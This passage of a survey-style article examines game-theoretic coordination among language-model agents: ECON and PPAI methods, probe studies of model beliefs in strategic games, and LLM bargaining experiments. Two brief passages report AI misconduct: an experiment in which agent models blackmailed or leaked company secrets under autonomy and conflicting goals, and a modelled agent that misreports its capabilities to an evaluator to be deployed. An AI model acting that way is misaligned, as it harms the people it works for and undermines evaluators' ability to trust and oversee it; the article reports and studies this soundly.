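Those actions are also very limited. A small neural network turns each executor's history into a list of numbers called its belief state, and uses it to set the language model's temperature, which determines how random the choice of words is, and a second sampling control. Training adjusts only the small networks, not the language models. In equilibrium, then, no executor could expect a higher reward from different settings of these two controls, but it might still do better by reasoning differently about the problem.

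Training shapes the belief state to predict rewards, and the state is not a set of probabilities for the other executors' types. An executor's reward depends on how similar its answer is to the coordinator's final answer, how correct the coordinator judges it to be, and how much it adds to the other answers. It can therefore earn part of its reward by agreeing with a coordinator that is wrong.

### What ECON's proofs establish

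Xie and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem for games with continuous choices to prove that an equilibrium exists. This was hardly in doubt, because a computer stores each setting to a limited number of digits, which makes the game finite. It is harder to show that training finds an equilibrium. At the key step of the proof, they assume that training can settle only where each executor's estimates of future reward are exactly right, which is most of what they need to prove.

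A further result limits regret. With *N* agents, *T* steps of learning and a discount factor γ, which reduces the value of later rewards, total regret grows no faster than

*N*√*T* / (1 − γ).

If this holds, 100 times as many steps bring only ten times as much total regret, so the average per step falls to a tenth. But the proof relies on two contradictory assumptions. It assumes a learning rate proportional to 1/√*t*, and it also uses standard conditions that require the squares of the learning rates to have a finite sum. Those squares are proportional to 1/*t*, so their sum grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does.

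Xie and colleagues contrast this with debate, for which they derive regret that grows in proportion to *T*. They do so by modelling debate as a zero-sum game that has no equilibrium unless the agents randomise. This model fits poorly when agents debate a maths problem, because they can all be right. The argument also compares each choice with the best reply to what the opponents actually did, a standard that even equilibrium play in rock-paper-scissors misses two times in three on average.

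### ECON's results and the coordinator's hint

ECON's benchmark results are more impressive than its proofs. The table shows each method's accuracy with Llama 3.1 70B on three sets of maths problems, and the average number of tokens (pieces of text) it used per problem on MATH. Self-consistency samples 64 answers from one model and takes the most common one.

| Method | MATH | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | Tokens on MATH |
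|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, three rounds | 71.58% | 86.32% | 41.98% | 2,155 |
| Self-consistency | 67.39% | 89.56% | 39.76% | 11,917 |
| ECON | 81.47% | 92.70% | 51.43% | 1,630 |

On the TravelPlanner test set, where agents must plan a trip under many constraints, ECON with GPT-4 Turbo produced fully acceptable plans 9.3% of the time, compared with 3.7% for debate. GPT-4 Turbo is old now, but the comparison between methods is still informative.

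Much of ECON's gain appears to come from the coordinator's strategy hints. On MATH, its accuracy fell from 81.47% to 71.35% when the coordinator gave no strategy, about the level of ordinary debate. The hints can be substantial. For a question about tipping on three pizzas, the coordinator told the executors to work out the subtotal, add 20% and sum the two, and gave them a template with blanks for the numbers. Accuracy also fell, to 72.31%, when the coordinator gave a detailed strategy that included an answer.

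The trained networks matter too. Accuracy fell to 75.3% when Xie and colleagues removed the part that combines the executors' belief states, and to 62.71% when they replaced the rewards with random ones. The second figure is hard to interpret because a network trained on random rewards may have learned bad settings, such as a temperature near the maximum of 2, where a language model's output may become incoherent. A more informative comparison would keep the hint and fix the temperature at an ordinary value for all executors.

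The gains could also come from the prompt, which instructs each executor to form a belief about what the others will answer and to make sure its solution "aligns with Bayesian Nash Equilibrium". A model may answer more carefully after such an instruction even if no equilibrium forms.

Xie and colleagues suggest that mixed teams do worse than teams of identical models because they have more trouble reaching equilibrium, but their results on MATH provide little evidence about equilibrium. With strong models, three copies of Llama 3.1 405B scored 89.24% and a mixed team scored 85.46%, but the mixed team also included smaller models. With weak models, the mixed team scored higher, at 74.24% compared with 67.70% for identical models.

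ECON also trains its agents' networks together, so it is a method for a team with one designer. It gives an executor no way to learn about an unfamiliar agent.

### PPAI: asking strangers how busy they are

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PPAI*, come closer to the case of unfamiliar partners. In their network each user runs one specialised agent and can send questions to anybody else's. An agent's hidden type is how quickly it handles questions and how many are arriving. A user updates its beliefs about this by Bayes' rule and picks the agent with the highest value of

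fit with the question − β × (expected load + delays),

where β determines how much waiting matters.

The belief update relies on the agents' own reports. An agent could claim to be busy to get less work, or idle to get more, so the reports are cheap talk. Agents also measure and announce their own skills. Wang and colleagues leave malicious agents and free riders to future work.

The paper proves that an equilibrium exists, but the proof is easy because each user's payoff in its equations depends only on that user's own choice. If a thousand users are about to pick the same agent, their calculated payoffs don't change until the agent's reported load rises. A later theorem assumes that users in the same game do slow each other down, which contradicts the earlier proof.

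In the main test, with five small models, PPAI roughly matched the best single agent on each subject. It scored 72.94% against that agent's 72.91% on general knowledge, 64.55% against 64.54% on school maths, and 57.46% against 58.08% on medicine. This is a real achievement, because a different agent was best on each subject and PPAI had to choose the right one. The result comes mainly from the part of the system that matches questions to skills, which uses no game theory. Raising β made answers faster and slightly less accurate, as any rule that avoids busy agents would be expected to do.

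### Coordinator, prompt or equilibrium?

BEACOF and ECON both add a coordinator, extra calls to the model and longer prompts. Any of these could improve results even if the agents are not near an equilibrium, and beating another multi-agent system doesn't show whether the improvement came from these additions or from equilibrium. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*, tested five debate systems on nine benchmarks and found that the systems did not consistently beat simpler single-agent methods, even with more computation. MAD's poor results on the medical questions are consistent with this finding.

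*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) makes the comparison stricter by giving one agent and a team the same number of thinking tokens. Across three model families and five team designs, the single agent did as well or better, except when it had trouble using the information in its prompt. Fang and colleagues report no single-model baseline. ECON beats single-model methods, including one that uses seven times as many tokens, so computation alone can't explain its results. A single model that writes itself a short hint before answering would be a harder baseline.

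Voting is another alternative that takes little compute. In the mathematical model of *Debate or Vote* (2025), an agent's expected belief in the right answer stays the same from one round of debate to the next, and a majority vote accounts for most of the improvement. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that the expected belief can rise if agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more likely to be correct. BEACOF relies on a similar assumption when it weights scores by the coordinator's confidence. The medical questions have known answers, so it would be easy to check whether the coordinator is more accurate when it is more confident.

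An experiment could isolate the contribution of beliefs by keeping BEACOF's coordinator, prompts and number of tokens the same and changing only the source of the estimates. One version would use the present scores, another would use shuffled scores, and a third would use the present scores and also apply Bayes' rule to each partner's choice of strategy. If the third did no better than the first, the signalling that perfect Bayesian equilibrium describes would not matter much for these tasks.

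Testing the equilibrium itself would require payoffs that the coordinator doesn't set. For each decision, one could change the agent's strategy, rerun the rest of the discussion, and check whether the final answer improved. Two agents over four rounds make eight decisions with two alternatives each, so the test would take 16 partial reruns per question and 3,200 for the whole medical set, which is feasible with models this small.

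## Whether language models form consistent beliefs and act on them

An agent that chooses poorly may have misjudged its partner, or judged it correctly and picked the wrong action. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium separates these failures with two conditions. Belief consistency concerns how an agent forms beliefs from evidence, and sequential rationality concerns how it acts on them. To test a language model on either condition, researchers need to find out what the model believes. They can ask it, decode its beliefs from its internal activity, or infer them from its choices.

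### Decoding a belief

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared what models state with what their internal activity contains. A language model processes a prompt in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. A *linear probe* uses weighted sums of these numbers to predict something, such as the probability that an opponent holds card 12. The researchers recorded hidden states at the last moment before the model named its action, in games where they knew the right answer. They chose the weights that best predicted that answer in some games, then tested the probe on others.

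They used three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, and three games:

- In repeated matrix games, two players each choose A or B in every round. The model sees the payoffs and all past moves. Its opponent picks at random with fixed probabilities, which the model has to infer.
- In an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, three players each hold one of 20 cards and bet for up to three rounds.
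- In The Chameleon, three of four players know a secret word. Everyone gives a one-word clue, and then the players vote on who doesn't know the word.

The probes predicted five hidden facts, including the opponent's strategy and card and the identity of the chameleon. For four of the five, the decoded beliefs were more accurate than the beliefs the models stated when asked. The exception was the secret word, which required a cruder method that compared the hidden state with the model's representation of each candidate word.

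The comparison somewhat favours the probes. A probe for the matrix games trained on about 2,600 solved examples, while the model answered without practice. A probe might also compute the answer itself from moves recorded in the hidden state. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained an equally simple formula on the raw payoffs and moves. It did almost as well as the probe at predicting the opponent's strategy, a task close to counting past moves. But it did no better than chance at finding the game's Nash equilibrium or identifying which of two types the opponent was, while the probe did clearly better than chance at both. The model must therefore have done some of the computation for those two tasks.

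### Do beliefs follow from the evidence?

Bayes' rule makes a precise prediction about how far each new move should shift a belief. Suppose the prompt states that an opponent of type 1 plays A 28% of the time and one of type 2 plays A 63% of the time. Each time the opponent plays A, the odds on type 2 should be multiplied by 0.63 / 0.28 = 2.25. In logarithms,

change in log-odds = log [Pr(move | type 2) / Pr(move | type 1)].

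Sobotka and colleagues measured coherence as the correlation between the actual and predicted changes across hundreds of games. A model can start from a wrong belief and still score well if it revises that belief correctly.

In early rounds, decoded beliefs followed Bayes' rule much better than stated ones, but both followed it less closely as play went on. The correlation for decoded beliefs fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games, and by turn 3 of poker and The Chameleon. Llama's early updates in the matrix games were about the right size, but its later ones were too small. For example, an update half the correct size on the logarithmic scale would multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 2.25.

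One possible explanation is that the models track how often the opponent has played A. After 20 rounds, one more move can change that frequency by at most five percentage points, so a belief based on it would barely change. When the two types' strategies are known, Bayes' rule gives the twentieth move as much weight as the first.

The results for poker and The Chameleon come closer to testing belief consistency as the equilibrium defines it, because there the evidence depends on what other players choose to do. The researchers measured how likely an opponent was to bet with each possible card by giving the opposing model each card in turn in that position and recording its probabilities. The correct belief therefore depended on the opponent's actual strategy. In an equilibrium, players know each other's strategies, but here the model had to guess. Its updates may have gone wrong because it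 misjudged how its opponents play, rather than because it misapplied Bayes' rule. That explanation doesn't apply to the matrix games, where the prompt stated both strategies.

Models also had trouble when they needed several steps to identify a type. The researchers tried three versions of the matrix game with two possible types:

1. The prompt gives each type's strategy, and the model has to match the opponent's moves to one of them. Probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time, where guessing would succeed half the time.
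2. Each type has one strategy for "blue" rounds and another for "red" rounds. Accuracy fell below 65%.
3. The types differ only in their payoffs. The model has to work out how each type would play in equilibrium and compare that with the history. Accuracy stayed low or fell further, in some cases almost to chance.

The third version is closest to Harsanyi's idea of a type and to the position of a lead that tries to infer a partner's aims from its behaviour. A more flexible probe showed the same decline, so the formula's simplicity doesn't explain it.

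The hidden states also represented some rounds more clearly than others. In round 15, a probe learned to recover the opponent's first and latest moves from Llama's hidden state much more quickly than the moves in between. Sobotka and colleagues warn that a partner could exploit this by behaving well at the start and end and cheating in the middle. That would work only if the moves that are easiest to decode also influence the model's choices most, which this test doesn't establish.

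### What happens to a belief during reasoning

The models in those experiments had to give their move at once. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first and is small by current standards. It played 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, 50 against each of five opponents. Each player got 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 5 and the other player 0. Every game lasted 30 rounds, but the prompt left out this number and gave only a 70% chance of another round. The model could see the last ten rounds.

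The five opponents followed fixed rules, which a language-model partner may not do. One always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, and one played tit-for-tat. The fifth, "grim", cooperated until the model defected once and then always defected.

The researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked two multiple-choice questions, one about what kind of opponent the model faced and one about what it would play. The table shows the answers before any reasoning and after all of it.

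| Opponent | Identified correctly: before | After | Probability of the best action: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.7% | 87.8% | 27.1% | 83.3% |
| Always defects | 90.6% | 96.0% | 34.2% | 93.6% |
| Random | 0.0% | 26.1% | 32.0% | 86.8% |
| Grim | 9.7% | 20.7% | 40.7% | 87.9% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49.3% | 51.4% | 71.3% | 35.2% |

Reasoning made the model much better at recognising an opponent that always cooperates, but hardly any better at recognising one that plays tit-for-tat. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model's final identification was wrong, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in the same reasoning. In one such round, the model identified tit-for-tat with near certainty for about 17 sentences, then reconsidered a defection in the history and switched to a wrong answer.

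The 94.6% figure is not enough to show that the model tends to abandon the right answer in particular, because its leading guess often changed several times within a round and would sometimes have been right by luck. We would also need to know how often the model dropped a wrong answer for the right one.

Sometimes the history of play isn't enough to identify the opponent's strategy. After ten rounds of mutual defection, an opponent that always defects looks the same as one that plays tit-for-tat or one that plays grim trigger and has been provoked by the model. Bayes' rule would then leave the model unsure, but Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that it expressed confusion less often as the game went on and became more confident whether or not it was right.

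### Do actions follow from beliefs?

In the same games, the model's beliefs tended to change before its actions did. Against every opponent, a shift in belief within a round predicted a later shift in intended action better than the reverse. In the median round, the model's belief reached its final value 29% of the way through its reasoning against the constant defector and 88% against tit-for-tat. Its choice of action settled only at 98%. When the model correctly recognised tit-for-tat, it usually cooperated, as it should.

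This order of events fits a model that acts on its beliefs, but much of its success could come from a general drift towards defection. Defecting is the best reply to the constant cooperator, the constant defector and the random player. Before reasoning, the model gave defection a probability of 27% to 34% against these three and tit-for-tat. After reasoning, this rose to 83% to 94% against the three, but also to 65% against tit-for-tat, where defecting is a mistake. Against the random player, the model usually defected without knowing whom it faced. It scored highly against grim by continuing to defect, which was the best reply only because the model had already made the mistake of setting off grim's permanent retaliation.

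Sequential rationality would also require the model to experiment when it can't tell which type of opponent it faces. Suppose that, after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat, provoked grim and constant defection are equally likely. Defecting for the rest of the game gives an expected total payoff of 1 / 0.3, or about 3.3. The model could instead cooperate once, defect in the next round while it sees whether the opponent cooperates in return, and then cooperate for good if it did. This plan earns about 6.9 against tit-for-tat and 2.3 against the other two, an average of 3.9. Testing the opponent this way is worthwhile whenever tit-for-tat has a probability above about 0.22, but a model that concludes too early that its opponent always defects will never run the test.

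The matrix games allow a more direct check because researchers can compute the best response to a belief and compare it with the model's play. Sobotka and colleagues found that the best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

That percentage overstates the problem because the comparison uses the model's full set of action probabilities, so a model that chose the better action 99% of the time would still count as having left something to gain. The size of the loss is more informative, and it was large. Llama's play achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over random choice. Best responses to its decoded beliefs would have achieved 96.2% of the remaining improvement. The researchers reached the same conclusion when they counted only the model's most likely action, and also when they used stated beliefs instead of decoded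 ones.

Part of the loss came from a bias toward the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response, but the probability it gave B when B was best was much lower and varied widely. The bias toward A persisted when the researchers listed B first. Kang's convergence theorem assumes that an agent carries out the plan it has chosen, and a bias toward one letter violates that assumption.

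Writing the decoded belief into the prompt reduced the letter bias and changed the models' choices considerably, but it did not reliably raise their payoffs. Designers can't assume that an agent given a better estimate of its partner will use it well.

The models also sometimes chose well without clear signs that they had identified the opponent. When the two types differed only in their payoffs, Llama picked the best response 94% of the time and Qwen3 86%, even though their beliefs about the type were hardest to decode in this case. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves. This shortcut works against an opponent whose behaviour never changes, but like the black-box programs of ad hoc teamwork, it gives a lead no basis for predicting how a partner would react to a new policy.

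### Newer models

Researchers can't read the hidden states of closed models, so the study relied on the beliefs these models stated. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 mini answered directly, while the other two could reason first.

The gap between beliefs and actions narrowed in games with two actions, but adding a third widened it again. Best responses to GPT-5.4 mini's stated beliefs would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, compared with 28.1% of games with three.

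The two reasoning models stated more accurate beliefs and showed little of the letter bias. They also identified types better in the blue-and-red version than in the simple one, probably because the second pair of strategies gave them more evidence and they could reason through it. Their updates still drifted from Bayes' rule over long games, but more slowly than the other models' updates did.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

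A probe can show that a hidden state contains an accurate estimate without showing that the model acts on it. Sobotka and colleagues accept this, and define a decoded belief as the information that a linear formula can recover just before the choice. They give several reasons to think that the model could at least use this information. Each part of the network first applies its own linear formula to the hidden state, so whatever a probe recovers is in a form that the next layer can use. The information also remains in the later layers, where the choice is formed. In Llama, the opponent's type suddenly became easier to decode around layer 30, and the model's action became easier to predict in layers 35 to 40.

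To test whether the decoded beliefs affect behaviour, the researchers pushed the hidden state in the direction that the probe associated with a different belief. They then checked whether the model's play moved closer to how it played when that belief was true. It did in around 70% of trials in the matrix games, where chance is 50%. In poker, gpt-oss stayed at about 50%, and steering towards a different secret word in The Chameleon also had no reliable effect. The decoded beliefs therefore have a weak influence on some choices.

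The model may hold the accurate belief but choose poorly given that belief, or it may act on a less accurate belief that the probe misses. In the second case, its choices could be best responses to that belief, and the failure would lie in the belief itself. This can't explain the letter bias, because an action's label doesn't change its expected payoff under any belief about the opponent.

Written reasoning is an incomplete record too. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a method that estimates which words the activity in a middle layer makes the model more likely to produce. In one tit-for-tat round, "exploit" appeared in these estimates 605 tokens before it appeared in the text. In about 70% of rounds, words related to punishment appeared in the estimates but never in the written reasoning. The method doesn't establish that these ideas changed the model's move.

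### Testing stated beliefs from the outside

An agent can't read an unfamiliar agent's hidden states, and in many cases it can't read the other agent's reasoning either. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents two tests that need only stated probabilities, decisions and the true outcomes. The researchers ask for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so that one answer can't influence the other.

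The first test is whether the stated probability includes everything the agent knows that matters to its decision. If so, the agent's decision should not be correlated with the truth among cases with the same stated probability. Suppose a lead states a probability of 0.4 that each of 100 partners is capable, and delegates to 20 of them. If 60% of those 20 turn out to be capable but only 35% of the other 80 do, the lead knew more than it stated.

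An agent that states random probabilities and acts at random would pass this test, so a second one checks that beliefs guide actions. As the stated probability of a condition rises, the agent should shift towards actions that are worth more when the condition holds. For an unknown with two possible states, write *d*ₐ for how much more action *a* is worth in the first state than in the second, and *q*ₐ(*p*) for the probability of choosing it at stated belief *p*. Then the sum

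Σ *q*ₐ(*p*) × *d*ₐ

must never fall as *p* rises. In the delegation game, *d* is 10 for delegating and 0 for working alone, so the lead must never become less likely to delegate as its stated belief in the partner's ability rises.

The tests can be run without knowing the agent's payoffs, because they check whether any values of *d* fit its choices. This is an advantage over the matrix-game experiments, which assume that points are the model's payoffs. The tests also allow for agents that choose partly at random, as language models do. But an agent with a badly mistaken belief can pass both tests, so they test sequential rationality and not belief consistency.

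Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to diagnosis tasks in four medical settings. The models' decisions revealed information about the patient that their stated probabilities left out, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. Symptoms aren't chosen to mislead a doctor, so these results may not carry over to partners that act strategically.

### Bargaining against a computed equilibrium

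If a game is simple enough to solve, researchers can compare a model's behaviour with an equilibrium without determining what the model believes. Liang and Xu (2026) did this in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations between agents. The agents were bargaining rather than working together, but both sides stood to gain from a deal, and one had to infer the other's type.

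A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Average demand is equally likely to be 80 units or 40, and only the buyer knows which. The two sides take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Each side also has a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, a deal in round 3 is worth 81% of the same deal in round 1.

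The prompts set out all of these rules, the payoff formulas, the discount factors and the prior, and included an instruction for the seller to update its belief from the buyer's actions. The experiment therefore tests whether models can play a game that the prompt describes, which is easier than recognising the game in an ordinary negotiation.

The benchmark for games that the seller opens comes from a bargaining model that Feng, Lai and Lu published in 2015. Liang and Xu worked out an equilibrium for games that the buyer opens. The quantities that maximise total profit are 80 for a high-demand buyer and 40 for a low-demand one. If the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts the first offer, while a low-demand buyer rejects it and makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts in round 2. If the buyer opens, each type proposes its own contract and the seller accepts in round 1. These outcomes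 average 1.25 rounds across the experiment.

A high-demand buyer may want to pass for a low-demand one, because the seller then expects a smaller profit and settles for less. Suppose the buyer is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.4, the seller is patient, with a discount factor of 0.9, and the buyer makes the first offer. Under the equations, an honest high-demand buyer earns a profit of about 338. If low-demand buyers ordered their ideal 40 units, a high-demand buyer could copy them and earn about 389. Low-demand buyers therefore order only about 38 units, which reduces the imitator's profit to 338. The smaller order separates the types, as attached tests do in the delegation game, because a high-demand buyer loses more by giving up units than a low-demand buyer does.

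The next table covers the 2,160 negotiations in the main experiment, in which each model bargained with a copy of itself. Surplus is both sides' combined profit as a share of the most they could have made. The flagship models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, and the baseline models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-14B.

| | Agreements | Rounds | Surplus | Surplus after discounting | Loss-making contracts |
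|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| All nine models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| Equilibrium | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

The models nearly always reached a deal, and usually a good one, but they took more than twice as long as the equilibrium predicts. Under the payoffs stated in their prompts, this delay accounted for most of the value they lost. The rounds take only seconds in real time, so Liang and Xu treat the discounted surplus as a stress test rather than an estimate of commercial losses. Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from low to high cut its average from 2.95 rounds to 2.53 and raised its discounted surplus from 70.7% to 78.5%.

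Slow bargaining doesn't prove that either agent was irrational, because holding out can be a best response to a partner that gives way later. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, it took 0.43 rounds longer to settle than GPT-5-mini did in the reverse pairing, and kept 65% of the surplus instead of 48%. The benchmark may also not be the only equilibrium, since Liang and Xu don't claim that theirs is unique when the buyer opens.

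The loss-making contracts are clearer failures. A buyer knows its own demand and a seller knows its own costs, so no belief about the other side could justify accepting an expected loss when rejecting the offer guarantees at least zero. The prompts also told both sides not to accept such offers. Most of these contracts came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models in the study without a reasoning mode. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the third baseline model, had a rate of 2.9%. The flagship models had a rate of zero, which suggests that this mistake is disappearing. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra have come out since the study.

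### Signals and priors in the negotiations

Buyers that opened the bargaining behaved much as the equilibrium predicts. Those with high demand asked for 77.8 units on average and those with low demand for 41.6, so their offers revealed their types. Sellers that opened asked for 60.5, roughly the average of 80 and 40. That quantity suits neither type. In equilibrium, the seller would instead make an offer that a high-demand buyer would accept and a low-demand buyer would refuse.

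When Liang and Xu classified the buyers' strategies turn by turn, low-demand buyers tried to signal their type in 64.7% of turns on average, compared with 21.9% for high-demand buyers. High-demand buyers imitated the other type in 13.8% of turns, and low-demand buyers did so in 1.3%. Signalling and imitation were each more common among the expected type, but they came at the wrong times. Imitation was rarest when the buyer was impatient, which is when it should be most tempting.

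The agents also didn't divide the surplus as the equilibrium predicts. An impatient buyer facing a patient seller should get about 13%, but got 40.2%. A patient buyer facing an impatient seller should get about 91%, but got 70.9%. The split varied widely between different companies' models. Buyers got 91.4% when Qwen3-Max played itself and 37.9% when GPT-5.2 did. The equilibrium depends only on payoffs and information, which were the same in both cases, so it can't explain this difference. It is therefore useful to know which model a partner runs on, even when the partner's abilities and aims are already known.

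One experiment varied the seller's prior by stating in the prompt that the probability of high demand was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. In every case, half of the buyers actually had high demand. The buyer was impatient and the seller patient. A seller that thinks high demand is more likely should hold out for more, and the buyer's share fell on average as the stated probability rose.

| Prior probability of high demand | All models | OpenAI | Google | Alibaba |
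|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44.2% | 28.1% | 31.1% | 72.8% |
| 0.5 | 40.2% | 23.4% | 28.5% | 68.3% |
| 0.7 | 37.1% | 20.1% | 19.2% | 71.0% |

The OpenAI and Google models changed their behaviour in response to the prior, but Alibaba's Qwen models did not do so consistently. Liang and Xu describe the overall trend as consistent with rational Bayesian updating. The trend is weak evidence of updating, because a seller could bargain harder after reading a higher number without updating its beliefs during the negotiation. The buyer's prompt also contained the prior, so some of the change may have come from buyers that expected a tougher seller.

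The averages also combine games in which the buyer made the first offer with games in which the seller did, and the equilibrium differs between the two. When the buyer opens, its first offer tells the seller its type, so the seller's prior should have no effect on the deal. A stricter test would report the two kinds of game separately and look for an effect of the prior only when the seller opens.

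## Why a language-model agent's type is hard to define and infer

In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the prompt named the buyer's two possible types and gave the probability of each. An agent that meets a stranger has neither the possible types nor their probabilities, and it isn't obvious what the types should be.

### What the type includes

In a language-model agent, several things could hold the private knowledge that makes up a type:

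- the *weights*, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds to any text
- the *system prompt*, which contains the operator's standing instructions
- the instructions of the *principal*, the person or firm the agent is working for on this job
- the tools it can use
- its memory of earlier work

Many agents run on the same few models, but knowing an agent's weights is not enough to know its type, because the same weights can behave very differently in different systems. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers to questions about a situation are a poor guide to what an agent built on that model would do in it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models from several developers worked as agents in a fictional company, where they could send emails and read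 confidential files. In some cases, models from every developer resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets to competitors. The same models did well on ordinary safety tests, and the misconduct appeared only once they had autonomy and conflicting goals.

An agent's type consists of the parts of its configuration (weights, prompt, instructions, tools and memory) that affect the game and that the other players can't see. If a marketplace publishes which model each agent runs on, the model is part of the rules of the game and only the rest belongs to the type.

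An agent's prompt may be a strategy rather than part of its type. Hao and colleagues describe a framework, LLM-Nash, in which an agent's strategy is its choice of reasoning prompt, and an equilibrium is a set of prompts that nobody wants to change. The right description depends on the question. A lead that meets an agent whose prompt is already fixed can treat that prompt as part of the agent's type. A marketplace that plans to reward tests should expect operators to rewrite their prompts in response, so it needs to treat the prompts as choices and the operators as the players.

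### A type that changes during the game

In Harsanyi's model, chance draws each player's type once, at the start of the game. But an agent's memory grows as it works, its operator may edit the prompt between jobs, and its developer may replace the weights without changing the model's name.

Some of these changes cause no difficulty. If an agent remembers an event from the game, that event is already part of the history, and the agent's strategy specifies how it responds. Private changes, such as a new instruction that only the partner receives, are harder. A modeller can handle them by expanding the type to include the changes the agent will go through and what will trigger them.

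The number of types then grows very quickly. Ten models, 20 system prompts, three optional tools and 50 kinds of memory give 10 × 20 × 8 × 50 = 80,000 types, even if none of these changes. A marketplace with records of a million jobs would have an average of 12.5 jobs per type to learn from.

If a partner has only three ways of behaving but may switch between them from one job to the next, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences over ten jobs. If the switch can also depend on a private event that may or may not occur after each job, the type must specify a way of behaving for 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 situations. There are 3¹⁰²³ such types, a number with 489 digits.

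One way to avoid listing the possible sequences of types is to give a rule for how a type changes. *Bayesian Markov Games with Explicit Finite-Level Types* (Chandrasekaran, Chen and Doshi, 2016) includes a player's beliefs about the others in that player's type. The player updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule after every observed action, so its type changes during play. This rule covers changes of belief, but not a new prompt or new weights.

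Another way is to group types that play alike. In the delegation game, all 80,000 configurations fall into two groups, capable and weak, because nothing else about a partner affects the payoffs. But each grouping works for only one game. If the next job is to write a manual, the same agents may fall into different groups. A grouping based on present behaviour, like the black-box programs of ad hoc teamwork, may also fail to predict how partners would respond to a new policy.

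### No agreed list and no agreed prior

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium also assumes that all players know the possible types and their probabilities. Nobody has such a list for the agents now in use. An agent can fail indefinitely if its list omits its partner's type, as with the "critical" lists in research on ad hoc teamwork.

An agent can be wrong about which game it is playing. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) describes an AI agent that misunderstands a test. The agent has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise, and it reports its capability level. A human evaluator can already see the agent's capabilities and is checking whether it is honest. The agent gets 1 if the evaluator deploys it and −1 if not. The evaluator gets 1 for deploying an honest agent, −5 for deploying a dishonest one, and 0 for refusing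 to deploy.

The agent instead believes that the evaluator sees only the agent's report and wants to deploy only agents with low capabilities. It also thinks that the evaluator understands the game the same way. An agent with high capabilities therefore reports low ones, and the evaluator spots the lie and refuses to deploy it.

No common prior can produce these beliefs. Call the true version of the game *H* and the agent's version *A*. Under a common prior *p*, the probability of *H* must equal the average probability that the agent gives to *H*, weighted by how likely each version is:

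*p*(*H*) = Pr(agent believes *H* | *H*) × *p*(*H*) + Pr(agent believes *H* | *A*) × *p*(*A*).

The agent is certain of *A* in both versions, so both terms are zero and *p*(*H*) must also be zero. But the evaluator is certain of *H*. Such cases aren't rare in theory. According to a textbook that Foxabbott and colleagues cite, the sets of beliefs that fit a common prior have measure zero among all possible sets, so, roughly, a set picked at random would almost never fit.

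Game theorists have several ways to do without an agreed list or prior, and each gives something up.

In 1985 Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed how to build a *universal type space*. It starts from the basic facts that players might be unsure of and contains every coherent hierarchy of beliefs about those facts, about others' beliefs, and so on, so the modeler doesn't have to choose which types to include. But the space is far too large to compute with. Even for a single yes-or-no fact, a first-level belief can be any number from 0 to 1, and a second-level belief is a probability distribution over all those numbers. The modeler also still has to supply a prior and list the basic facts. If the list leaves out whether the partner's operator can read the lead's messages, no type in the space includes a belief about it.

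Foxabbott and colleagues give each agent its own model of the game, which includes what it thinks the others believe. The models are influence diagrams, graphs that link chance events, decisions and payoffs. They prove that a Nash equilibrium still exists if everything is finite and the players have perfect recall. However, the equilibrium no longer requires agents to regard each other as rational. In one equilibrium of the example, the evaluator would act at random in the agent's version of the game. The evaluator is certain that this version isn't real, so planning to act randomly in it doesn't lower its expected payoff. The agent believes that version is real, so it must expect random behaviour from an evaluator that it has every reason to think rational. Nash equilibrium allows empty threats for a similar reason.

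**Beliefs of limited depth.** Foxabbott and colleagues therefore propose a *recursive best response*, which cuts the hierarchy off at a fixed depth and solves it from the bottom up:

1. The agent thinks that the evaluator expects honest reports.
2. In the agent's version of the game, the evaluator's best response is to deploy only agents that report low capabilities.
3. The agent's best response to that is always to report low capabilities.
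4. The real evaluator foresees this, looks at the agent's true capabilities and deploys it only if the report is true.

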